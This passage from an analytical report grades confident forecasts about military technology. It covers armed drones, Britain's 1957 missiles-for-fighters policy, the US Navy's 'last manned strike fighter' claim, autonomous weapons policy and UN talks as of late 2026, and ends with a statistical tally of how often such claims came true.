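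It is also doubtful that the superpowers were cooperating. Carter did make his decision depend on Soviet behaviour, which is some evidence of cooperation. But he rejected Brezhnev's offer, and the Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* describes what he asked for as "some unspecified reciprocal restraint". The Soviet Union went on deploying SS-20s, and the United States then built the neutron warheads. The restraint came mainly from disagreement within NATO over who should take responsibility for the weapon. A case list that counts the episode as a success therefore overstates how well two rivals can restrain themselves without an agreement.

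The result also depends on the claim being graded. The table shows grades for unqualified predictions that someone could have made in summer 1977, when the Pentagon hoped to deploy the weapon by 1979.

| Possible prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will make a working neutron warhead | The United States had tested one in 1962 | None, because it was already true |
| The United States will produce the battlefield version and keep it in service | It did so from 1981 until about 1992 | Held late |
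| NATO will base it in Europe | No ally took it | Failed |
| Someone will use it in war | Nobody did | Failed |
| It will make massed tanks useless | Soviet tank armies stayed in East Germany until the Cold War ended | Failed |

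## Pilotless aircraft and the end of the pilot

People have confidently forecast since the 1940s that armed pilotless aircraft, or drones, would become ordinary weapons and that pilotless weapons would replace aircraft with pilots. Armed drones did become ordinary, but it took more than eighty years from the first attempts to build them. The forecast that pilotless weapons would replace piloted aircraft has failed both times that someone confidently made it about a particular air force or navy.

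### The long wait for the armed drone

In 1918 the US Army tested the Kettering Bug, a small wooden biplane full of explosives. After a preset number of engine turns it shed its wings and fell. The war ended before anyone used it in combat. In 1944 the US Navy sent about fifty radio-controlled attack drones with television cameras against Japanese positions in the Pacific. Roughly half of them hit, but the navy dropped the programme because its ordinary aircraft were already doing the job. In the 1960s the navy put small drone helicopters armed with torpedoes on its destroyers, and lost more than half of the roughly 750, many of them when the electronics or the control link failed.

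General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the American army's air forces in the Second World War, made the best-known early forecast. He said in 1945 that the next war "may be fought by airplanes with no men in them at all". The next war, in Korea, relied on pilots, but this report does not count his remark as a claim of inevitability because he said "may".

Drones succeeded first as scouts. American drones flew more than 3,000 missions over South-East Asia during the Vietnam War, mostly to take photographs, and in 1982 Israel used drones to find and confuse Syrian air defences in Lebanon. A scouting drone can bring its film home for someone to study later, but an attack requires operators to see the target live and control the aircraft from far away. Satellite links and satellite navigation made this practical in the 1990s. The Predator, a slow American propeller drone that could stay in the air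 for about a day, flew unarmed over Bosnia in 1995. The US Air Force first fired a missile from one in February 2001, and sent armed Predators to Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September. Pentagon spending on drones rose from $284 million in the 2000 fiscal year to $2.1 billion in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*.

Even specialists in military technology missed much of this. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, says that nobody in the mid-1990s predicted that the United States would use long-range drones to hunt individuals and small groups of terrorists. Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings Institution analyst who had published forecasts of military technology for 2000 to 2020, later admitted he had underrated robotics.

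The Predator worked because the people it hunted had no air defences. In 2020, in a six-week war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan showed that drones could also help beat an army. It used Turkish drones that fired missiles and Israeli ones that dived into their targets, and it flew old crop-dusting biplanes over the front to make Armenian air defences reveal their positions. Armenia lost well over a hundred tanks. But its air defences were mostly old Soviet systems, so sceptics could still doubt that drones would do as well against a stronger opponent.

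### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine removed most of that doubt. Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024, and in 2025 its government planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones, which a soldier steers into the target using the drone's camera. Russia launched more than 6,000 larger, long-range drones at Ukraine in July 2025 alone, some of them decoys. Early that year Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said drones were causing about 70% of the casualties on both sides, a figure nobody outside the two armies can check.

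The main reason is cost. Wirtz quotes Mark Milley, a former head of the American armed forces, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who wrote in 2024 that ten drones costing $500 each could immobilise a $10 million Russian tank, a cost ratio of 2,000 to one. This overstates the drone's advantage, because many Russian tanks cost less than half as much and jamming brings down many drones. But even if the tank costs $4 million and the attacker needs forty drones, the attacker spends only $20,000, a ratio of 200 to one. Milley and Schmidt also said that drones had destroyed two-thirds of the Russian tanks lost in the war.

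Drones have serious weaknesses too. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. They also found that drones worked better with artillery, which forces infantry to take cover and disrupts the enemy's jammers and air defences. Wirtz thinks it is too early to judge drones in general, and can imagine that an army with good jamming and its own drones could break through before the defender's drones had much effect.

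Countermeasures have not pushed drones off the battlefield, because each side has found ways round them. When jammers cut the radio link between drone and operator, both armies began flying drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which nobody can jam. Other drones use software to steer themselves over the last stretch. To stop drones, soldiers hang nets over roads and carry shotguns. Ukraine also makes interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars and ram long-range drones costing tens of thousands, so the defender can spend less than the attacker, unlike in missile defence.

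The claim that *armed pilotless aircraft will become ordinary weapons* therefore **held late**. The count excludes it because Arnold hedged his version, and no equally prominent speaker before 2001 seems to have made the claim with near-certainty. Less famous people may have done so, but writers seldom quote forecasts that came true.

### Missiles instead of fighters

The first important forecast that pilots would disappear was that guided missiles would replace them. In April 1957 Duncan Sandys, the British minister of defence, published a White Paper, a formal statement of government policy, announcing a missile system that "will, in due course, replace the manned aircraft of Fighter Command", according to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *The 1957 Defence White Paper Cancelled Projects*. Sandys judged that the Royal Air Force was unlikely to need any fighter more advanced than the P1,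 which became the Lightning, and he stopped work on more advanced fighters.

Sandys's case against fighters was mostly an argument against trying to defend Britain at all. It resembled Baldwin's argument of 1932, with hydrogen bombs in place of ordinary ones. Airminded, a historian's blog, cites a secret official report of 1955 that estimated ten hydrogen bombs could cause 12 million civilian casualties. If a hundred bombers attacked with one bomb each, and fighters shot down 90 of them, ten would still get through. No air force had come near shooting down 90% of attacking bombers in the Second World War. Sandys also had orders to save £100 million. In June 1957 Air & Space Forces Magazine published a British analyst's view that economic pressure had forced the country into the missile age before the missiles were ready.

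Sandys was more cautious in the House of Commons. He said that Britain was "unquestionably moving towards a time" when missiles would increasingly replace fighters, but that the change would take many years and leave "a very wide variety of roles" for manned aircraft (Hansard, 1957). That May, a government speaker told the House that fighters and missiles would complement each other for many years. Later that month, the minister of supply confirmed that the ban on new fighters applied only to the RAF, so the Royal Navy could still order them.

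In November, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, Sandys claimed that recent developments had "strikingly confirmed" his policy, according to Hansard. He said the policy was based on the assumption that rockets and guided missiles would "play a major part in military affairs". That assumption was correct, but much weaker than the claim that they would replace fighters. Evidence that ballistic missiles worked did not show that anti-aircraft missiles could do everything a fighter did.

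The White Paper did less damage to the aircraft industry than many later accounts suggest. The aviation historian Tony Buttler told the Royal Aeronautical Society that the government had already dropped, between 1953 and 1956, three fighter projects whose cancellation writers often blame on the White Paper. The official list of cancellations, which the minister of supply gave Parliament in November 1957, named only a supersonic bomber, a supersonic fighter and a research aircraft. But the policy ended hopes of a British order for other designs, and the test pilot Roland Beamont recalls in *TSR2 with Hindsight* that it stopped the development of new supersonic aircraft for two years. The government then asked for a new crewed low-level strike aircraft.

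By February 1965 Britain was buying Phantom fighters from the United States. Denis Healey, by then defence secretary, explained in the Commons that in several theatres British pilots had only subsonic aircraft, while possible opponents were flying supersonic Soviet MiG-21s. Britain later helped develop the Typhoon, the fighter that now guards its airspace. The Bloodhound, the long-range anti-aircraft missile that was supposed to take over from fighters, left service in 1991, and Britain did not replace it with another of its kind.

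The claim that missiles would replace the RAF's fighters failed. The White Paper gave no date beyond "in due course", but Sandys presented the policy as a five-year plan and expected the change to take "a good number of years". Nearly seventy years have now passed. His other forecast, that ballistic rockets would replace Britain's nuclear bombers, largely came true in 1969, when submarines with Polaris missiles took over the main nuclear role.

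A missile could do a nuclear bomber's job of delivering a bomb to a city whose position everyone knew years in advance, but it could not do all of a fighter's job. A fighter on patrol often has to fly up to an unidentified aircraft, find out what it is and perhaps escort it away, while a missile can only destroy the aircraft or leave it alone. Buttler's account likewise ends with the government realising that fighters had uses besides shooting down bombers.

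### A third of the fleet

In 2000 the US Congress tried to bring about the change by law. The defence authorisation act for 2001 set a goal that a third of the aircraft in the American deep-strike force, which attacks targets far behind enemy lines, would be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015 (Laird, *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research, Development, Test, Acquisition*). The congressional committee promoting the idea added about $246 million to speed up the technology.

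The count excludes these because they were targets, but they are still useful evidence because Congress, unlike a forecaster, controls the military's money. In 2006 Congress asked for a progress report on the ground vehicles. A law the next year required the Pentagon to prefer unmanned systems in new programmes. Anyone who wanted to develop a manned system first had to certify that an unmanned one could not do the job.

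Neither goal was close to being met. In 2010 the deep-strike force still consisted of crewed bombers and fighters. The Pentagon had been developing a stealthy combat drone for both the air force and the navy, but its 2006 defence review ended the joint programme, as the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* recounts. The air force was to develop a new bomber instead. That bomber, the B-21, first flew in 2023 with a crew, although the air force had once wanted a version that could fly without one.

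The navy was supposed to develop a long-range drone for its aircraft carriers. An experimental one landed on a carrier in 2013, but the navy gradually relaxed its requirements, asking first for a stealthy attack aircraft and then for a surveillance aircraft. In 2016 it settled on a tanker that will refuel piloted fighters in the air.

The army did worse. It had bought thousands of small robots to find and disarm roadside bombs, but these were not combat vehicles. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that the army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. Driving across rough ground among people and obstacles is harder for a machine than flying through mostly empty air, which is one reason unmanned aircraft spread before unmanned ground vehicles. By Laird's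 figures, 93% of the Pentagon's planned budget for unmanned systems in 2010 was for aircraft.

### The last manned strike fighter

In April 2015, Ray Mabus, the civilian head of the US Navy and Marine Corps, made the clearest claim about replacing pilots. He said that after the F-35 his department would "almost certainly" never buy or fly another strike fighter with a pilot, and that it should not. According to Fox News' *Navy secretary says future Navy fighter planes will be unmanned*, Mabus was arguing that unmanned systems had to become normal in more and more areas, and he planned a new navy office for them.

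"Almost certainly" meets Sherman Kent's threshold, so the claim counts. It was a little narrower than the headlines, because Navy Times' *SECNAV* (2015) reports that Mabus expected pilots to remain for dogfighting. The air force disagreed within two weeks. Lieutenant General Stephen Hoog objected to Mabus's "flat, absolute assertion" in Breaking Defense's *Air Force Begs To Differ With Mabus* (2015). Breaking Defense's *Mabus Sticks With UCLASS Approach* (2015) describes how Mabus also annoyed supporters of drones, who thought his own carrier drone programme was too timid.

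On 29 September 2026 the navy gave Boeing a contract for a new piloted strike fighter, the F/A-XX. Newsroom America's *Department of War and U.S. Navy Award Boeing Contract for F/A-XX* (2026) puts the development phase, which includes several test aircraft, at more than $20 billion. The F/A-XX will at first fly alongside the navy's F/A-18s and eventually replace them. The acting navy secretary said it would help the world's best aviators "fight, win, and come home safe".

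Mabus's claim that *the F-35 will be the navy's last manned strike fighter* therefore **failed**. A strict grader could wait until the F/A-XX enters service, since governments sometimes cancel aircraft after paying for prototypes, and the Pentagon had tried to freeze this one, according to *Boeing Wins F/A-XX Next Generation Navy Stealth Fighter Contract* (Trevithick, 2026). But Mabus's claim was about what the navy would "buy", and it is now buying the F/A-XX. His department proved him wrong in eleven years, less time than it usually takes to develop a fighter. He had left office in January 2017, so he could not carry out his own forecast.

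The air force had already chosen a piloted fighter of its own in March 2025, when it picked Boeing to build the F-47. Boeing now also has the navy's F/A-XX programme (Losey 2026, *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy’s F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*). The air force plans to buy at least 185 F-47s (TechRadar, *US Air Force says the F-47 remains on track*). Boeing is building test aircraft, and the first flight is due in 2028 (Stassis 2026, *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight*).

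This outcome was not certain either. In 2024 the air force paused the project to reconsider its cost and design, and The Strategist's *The doubtful future of the US Air Force's planned NGAD fighter* describes people in Washington debating whether it was only paused or had ended. Britain, Japan and Italy are developing a piloted fighter together, and China has flown at least two new stealthy designs since December 2024.

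### Why pilots stayed

Cheap drones beat expensive aircraft only at some jobs. An F-35 costs roughly $80 million, so an air force that loses one in every hundred flights loses $800,000 worth of aircraft per flight, not counting fuel or the pilot, who took years to train. Losing a $500 drone on each flight costs far less. But an F-35 can carry several tonnes of weapons hundreds of kilometres, while the drone carries a kilogram or two of explosive perhaps twenty kilometres. A drone that could do the F-35's work would need similar engines, sensors and stealth, and would cost far more than $500. Commanders would be less willing to lose it, which removes much of the advantage of leaving out the pilot.

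Pilotless aircraft are also hard to control against a strong opponent, who will jam the link to the operator on the ground or attack the satellites that carry it. The Predator's operators did not face this problem over Afghanistan. When the link fails, a pilot in the cockpit can still see and decide, but a pilotless fighter would have to decide for itself, perhaps including whom to attack, which raises the question of autonomous weapons.

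Critics of the armed forces also blame pilots' careers. Pilots hold most of the senior posts in the US Air Force, and an officer who has spent a career flying may find it hard to believe that aircraft don't need pilots. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, complained in 2008 that getting the air force to send more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan was like "pulling teeth". The navy's gradual retreat from a carrier strike drone, despite money and clear instructions from above, also fits this explanation. But it can't be the full explanation, because China's air force has different politics and a large drone industry to draw on, and it is still developing fighters with pilots.

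Drones have replaced pilots in some work. In February 2024 the US Army cancelled a new scout helicopter after spending about $2 billion on it, partly because the war in Ukraine had shown that drones could do much of the scouting. Japan decided in 2022 to replace its attack helicopters with drones. Helicopters that fly low and slowly are easy to shoot down, and small drones can do some of the same work. Small drones in Ukraine have also taken over work from artillery and anti-tank missiles. Fast jets remain important even there. Russian jets drop large numbers of heavy glide bombs from behind their own lines, and Ukraine spent years asking for F-16s, which began to arrive in 2024.

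The American services now plan to fly pilotless escorts, which they call collaborative combat aircraft, alongside the piloted F-47 and F/A-XX. The escorts will carry extra missiles or sensors and take risks that a commander would not ask of a pilot. Two competing designs, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025. In 2023 the air force used a planning figure of 1,000 escorts, two for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s. If it bought them all, two-thirds of the aircraft in that force would have no pilot, twice the share that Congress wanted in the deep-strike fleet by 2010. Pilots would still fly the rest and direct the escorts. The F-15 entered service in 1976 and is still flying, so if the F-47 lasts as long, the air force will need fighter pilots until about 2080.

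## Autonomous weapons

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let drones act by themselves. Ukraine and Russia both use software that steers a drone through the last part of its attack after a soldier has chosen the target. Far fewer weapons also choose the target, and nobody yet knows whether armies will come to rely on them.

### Who chooses the target

Since 2012 the US Department of Defense has called a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself once activated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) explains the Pentagon's three levels of autonomy in more familiar terms. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person "in the loop" picks the targets. A supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets, but a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon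 picks its own targets with nobody watching to stop it.

By this definition the Predator was not autonomous, because a crew on the ground chose what it attacked. A homing missile that steers itself towards an aircraft is only semi-autonomous, because the pilot who fired it chose the aircraft.

Some older weapons do select and attack targets without human help. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own, because a crew has only seconds to react. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives into a radar whose signal it detects. Under a literal reading of the definition, autonomous weapons existed before most of the argument about their inevitability began. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, although a mine goes off without any further human decision.

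These machines detect targets that resemble almost nothing else. Most people arguing about autonomous weapons have in mind the much harder task of telling a soldier from a farmer, or a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering. Machines can fail even at the easier task. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing the three men aboard. People were supervising the batteries, but they had very little time to question the computer's identifications.

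### Who said it would happen

Thomas Adams, a retired American army officer, made the clearest early claim in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He wrote that weapons then on the horizon would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct, and insisted that this was not science fiction. The claim qualifies for the count because he said "will". If "on the horizon" meant 25 years, a long time even for a weapons programme, that period ends about now, and people still choose most targets. But Adams was describing a trend and gave no date for its end, so his claim stays **open**. Anderson and Waxman's claim that such weapons will arrive "sooner or later" is also open.

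The best-known statement from the other side is an open letter that AI and robotics researchers published in July 2015 through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead, it was "obvious" that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Because their prediction was conditional and they were asking for a ban, the letter is a warning and belongs in the separate tally. They also wrote that deployment was feasible within years rather than decades.

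President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine, which makes millions of drones, told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that it was "only a matter of time", and not much time, before drones attacked people with no human involved. He was asking for global rules on AI in weapons, so his statement is closer to a warning, though on its own it is an inevitability claim.

Other recent forecasts are about drones in general. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, quotes Eric Schmidt's claim that the future of war "will be dictated and waged by drones". Schmidt has a stake in this because he runs a company that makes drones for Ukraine. The essay disagrees with him because the war there had settled into trenches, artillery and attrition. But it also confidently forecasts that calls for legal regulation of such weapons will fail.

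Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, used a historical analogy when he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. He named the project to create it after the Battle of Agincourt, where an English army with longbows beat a larger French one in 1415. France later won the Hundred Years' War, as Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

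### What armies use in late 2026

Soldiers still steer most small attack drones in Ukraine. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. With terminal guidance, the soldier marks a vehicle on the screen, and software compares successive camera images to keep the drone pointed at it, even if the link fails.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, each hit takes about seven ordinary drones but only one or two guided ones. If an ordinary drone costs $500 and guidance doubles the price, the cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to about $1,300. That saving is a good reason to buy the software, but the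 supply started small. In July 2025 the company Auterion promised Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for under 1% of the small attack drones that Ukraine planned to buy that year.

Target recognition software trained on battlefield video marks a probable tank or soldier, and the operator accepts or rejects the suggestion. A person still decides, but may check the suggestion only briefly. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. If the officers were right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because a person approved each strike, even though the software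 did most of the target selection.

There is little evidence that weapons have carried out attacks nobody approved. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but the experts did not say that the drones had killed anyone that way. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out such attacks on a small scale, though the company had an interest in promoting its product. Activists said in November 2026 that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in select instances but not widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Since activists have reason to describe the danger as close, their statement is fairly good evidence that deployment was limited.

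Wreckage seldom shows whether a drone attacked without human approval. A recovered chip may be able to recognise tanks, but whether the drone waits for approval can depend on a software setting.

Fibre-optic drones reduce the pressure to remove the operator, because a person can keep control until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs an operator while it flies. An army short of soldiers would gain a lot if one person could launch twenty drones and leave them to find and attack targets.

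### Lasers, bullets and the value of a weapon

Charli Carpenter concluded on the Duck of Minerva blog that no military technology is inevitable. She cited blinding lasers and expanding, or "dum-dum", bullets. These bullets flatten on impact and make larger wounds. Britain used them in colonial wars, but a conference at The Hague banned them in 1899, before armies had used them widely against each other. Carpenter also cited research that found wide compliance with that ban. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked remarkably well so far.

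These cases refute the claim that armies will use any weapon that works. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, as a commenter under Carpenter's post argued, because autonomous weapons offer a far larger tactical advantage. An army that gives up expanding bullets or blinding lasers can still fire ordinary bullets. Another commenter wrote that the Pentagon had drafted the text of the laser ban and worked hard for agreement on it, which would have been surprising if it had wanted the weapon badly.

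Scharre and Lamberth review the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on whether limits succeed. Lena Trabucco, who studies military law, similarly writes for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. She also doubts that the bullet ban was such a success, because many colonial powers argued that it covered only wars between European nations. Italy later treated Ethiopia in much the same way when it used gas there.

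Scharre and Lamberth argue that states sometimes ban useful weapons, and gas partly supports this, since it was useful to defenders. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack would be easy to state, as "no gas" was, but much harder to check. Trabucco notes that inspectors could count chemical stockpiles, while algorithms leave few physical traces.

The submarine rule is a closer parallel. A captain who obeyed it had to surface and risk his boat, and a drone that must wait for approval may fail whenever jamming cuts the link. If so, armies at war will be tempted to break an approval rule for the same reason. Cables and better radios would ease the problem and are probably the best hope of making such a rule last.

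### The Pentagon's directive and Anthropic

The American directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not ban them. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official whom Carpenter had earlier named among her opponents, told reporters in 2023 that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, and it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 version nor its 2023 replacement made clear what level was appropriate or who would decide.

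On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. He also ordered annual reviews, which put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

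That June the Senate Armed Services Committee borrowed the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" for its draft defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. But Human Rights Watch had found the phrase about human judgment unclear.

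Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier that makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that February that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with the company, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept humans responsible for the use of force.

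Courts have disagreed about the designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Trump's June memorandum goes further than the designations by ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

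OpenAI's quick agreement fits the race argument, since one company's refusal left the work to a competitor. But the dispute probably matters less for drones than for other military systems. A drone needs a small image-recognition program that many companies can supply and that runs on a cheap chip, whereas Claude is a large model that runs in data centres. Such models are more likely to help staff gather information and propose targets. CSIS's analysis argues that the whole chain from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted that, its definition would cover much more than drones.

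### Geneva and Shenzhen

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

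Løvold (2026) describes the last night of drafting from the campaigners' side in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The majority first gave up its demand for a binding protocol. At about two in the morning, it proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the mention of prohibitions.

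The conference gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write the instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. Jurist reported that the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold thinks governments serious about a treaty must now look elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines did so in the 1990s and got a ban that most countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same pressure, and its members would be giving up a weapon that could be more useful than mines.

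Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Shenzhen the same month. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). In the Chinese account, the United States and China should keep AI "always under human control", which need not refer to weapons. Bessent's version is also loose, because an officer who orders a hundred autonomous drones to search a valley is "involved". Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower and much easier to interpret.

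### What would settle the claims

The Phalanx already meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, so a fair test needs a narrower one. In the table, an autonomous weapon is one that searches an area, selects a person or vehicle that nobody had chosen beforehand, and attacks it without anyone's approval.

| Claim | Holds if | Fails if | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Independent evidence confirms a working version | Only makers' claims and staged demonstrations exist | End of 2030 |
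| Fielding | At least two major armed forces buy them by the thousand and keep them in service | Forces buy only trial batches, or soon drop them | End of 2030 |
| Use | An army makes thousands of such attacks in one war | Such attacks remain isolated | End of 2030 |
| Dominance | They cause most losses in a war between two well-equipped armies, and an army without them cannot hold its ground | Defences blunt them, or weapons under human control do as well | End of 2035 |

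The 2030 dates allow five years for Zelensky's "not much" time. The 2035 date allows two decades for the 2015 researchers' "years, not decades", which is the longest period that phrase can reasonably mean.

The building claim will probably hold, but Saker's account isn't enough to confirm it, because Saker makes the drones and the test requires independent evidence. The fielding claim will more likely than not hold, because the missing step is mostly software and the cost of a hit falls so much. The dominance claim has the weakest support. The researchers compare autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov, a cheap weapon that spread widely, but armies that had it still lost wars.

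According to Vincent, the Pentagon plans to have its Autonomous Warfare Command working by 1 October 2027 and to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Opening the command on time would not settle the fielding claim, because it is meant to supply "unmanned capabilities" of every kind, including drones that people steer. The use claim could stay unresolved even after 2030. Armies have little reason to publish the software records that would show whether a person approved an attack, and some may prefer to say that one did.

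## How often the claims held

Twelve claims from the closed cases meet all four conditions for the count. Three held, one held in part and eight failed. None of the twelve is about the neutron bomb, because people who made forecasts about it hedged, gave no date or predicted that it would not arrive. In the table, the speaker's own words are in quotation marks.

| Speaker and year | Claim | Kind | Grade |
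|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, 1913 | A submarine used against commerce "must sink her captures" | Use | Held |
| Scott, 1914 | Submarines have doomed the big-gun battleship | Dominance | Failed |
| Fries and West, 1921; Haldane, 1925 | Armies will use gas in the next great war ("certain"; "almost certainly") | Use | Failed |
| Douhet, 1921 | People in bombed cities will force their government to make peace before its army and navy can mobilise | Dominance | Failed |
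| Fries, 1927 | "Tanks and chemicals will be the determining factor in the next war" | Dominance | Failed |
| Baldwin, 1932 | No power on earth can protect the man in the street from bombing | Use | Held |
| Baldwin, 1932 | "The bomber will always get through" | Dominance | Held in part |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1949 | American restraint "will not prevent" a hydrogen bomb elsewhere | Building | Held |
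| Sandys, 1957 | Missiles "will, in due course, replace" the RAF's fighters | Dominance | Failed |
| Kennedy, 1960 | "10, 15, or 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 | Building | Failed |
| McNamara, 1966 | The United States cannot keep a missile defence at its first size | Fielding | Failed |
| Mabus, 2015 | The F-35 "almost certainly will be" the navy's last manned strike fighter | Dominance | Failed |

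The claims by Sandys and Mabus are dominance claims because each man said a new kind of weapon would make an older kind unnecessary.

### How much twelve claims can tell

If only complete successes count, 3 of the 12 claims held, or 25%. If Baldwin's partial success counts fully, 4 of 12 held, or 33%, and if it counts as half, the share is 29%.

Twelve claims are too few to estimate the underlying rate closely. The 95% interval for 3 successes in 12 runs from about 5.5% to 57%. If every confident claim of this sort had the same 5.5% chance of coming true, a set of twelve would contain three or more successes only about one time in forty. If the chance were 57%, it would contain three or fewer about as rarely. Any rate between those two could plausibly have produced the record in the table. If Baldwin's claim counts as a full success, the interval runs from 10% to 65%.

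Some of the grades are also open to dispute. A grader who decided every doubtful case in the speakers' favour would count the gas claim as partly correct, drop Kennedy's claim and leave Mabus's undecided. The result would be five full or partial successes in ten, or 50%. A strict grader would fail Baldwin's claim about the bomber and get 25%.

The interval assumes that the twelve claims are a random sample and independent of one another, and both assumptions are false. The sample is a hand-picked set of well-known claims about well-known weapons, and a few different choices would have changed the share that came true. For example, Sandys was largely right that rockets would replace Britain's nuclear bombers, and adding that forecast as a success would raise the share to 4 of 13, or 31%. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article about why American officials expect too much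 of new weapons, quotes a US Navy research official who said that electromagnetic weapons such as the rail gun "will play a critical role in the future of naval warfare". A rail gun fires projectiles with magnetic fields instead of explosives. The navy cancelled its programme in 2021, after fifteen years and about $500 million. Adding that claim as a failure would lower the share to 3 of 13, or 23%.

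The same article quotes two Army officials who were just as sure about missile defence. In 1961 Richard Morse, the Army's research director, testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus system. In 1966 Stanley Resor, the secretary of the Army, said of its successor, Nike-X, that "All major engineering problems have been solved". Both men were describing the state of a design, not forecasting that a system would be deployed. Anyone who counted their statements as forecasts would probably grade them as failures, since the Army never built Nike-X as Resor knew it and the country ended up with one site that it shut within months.

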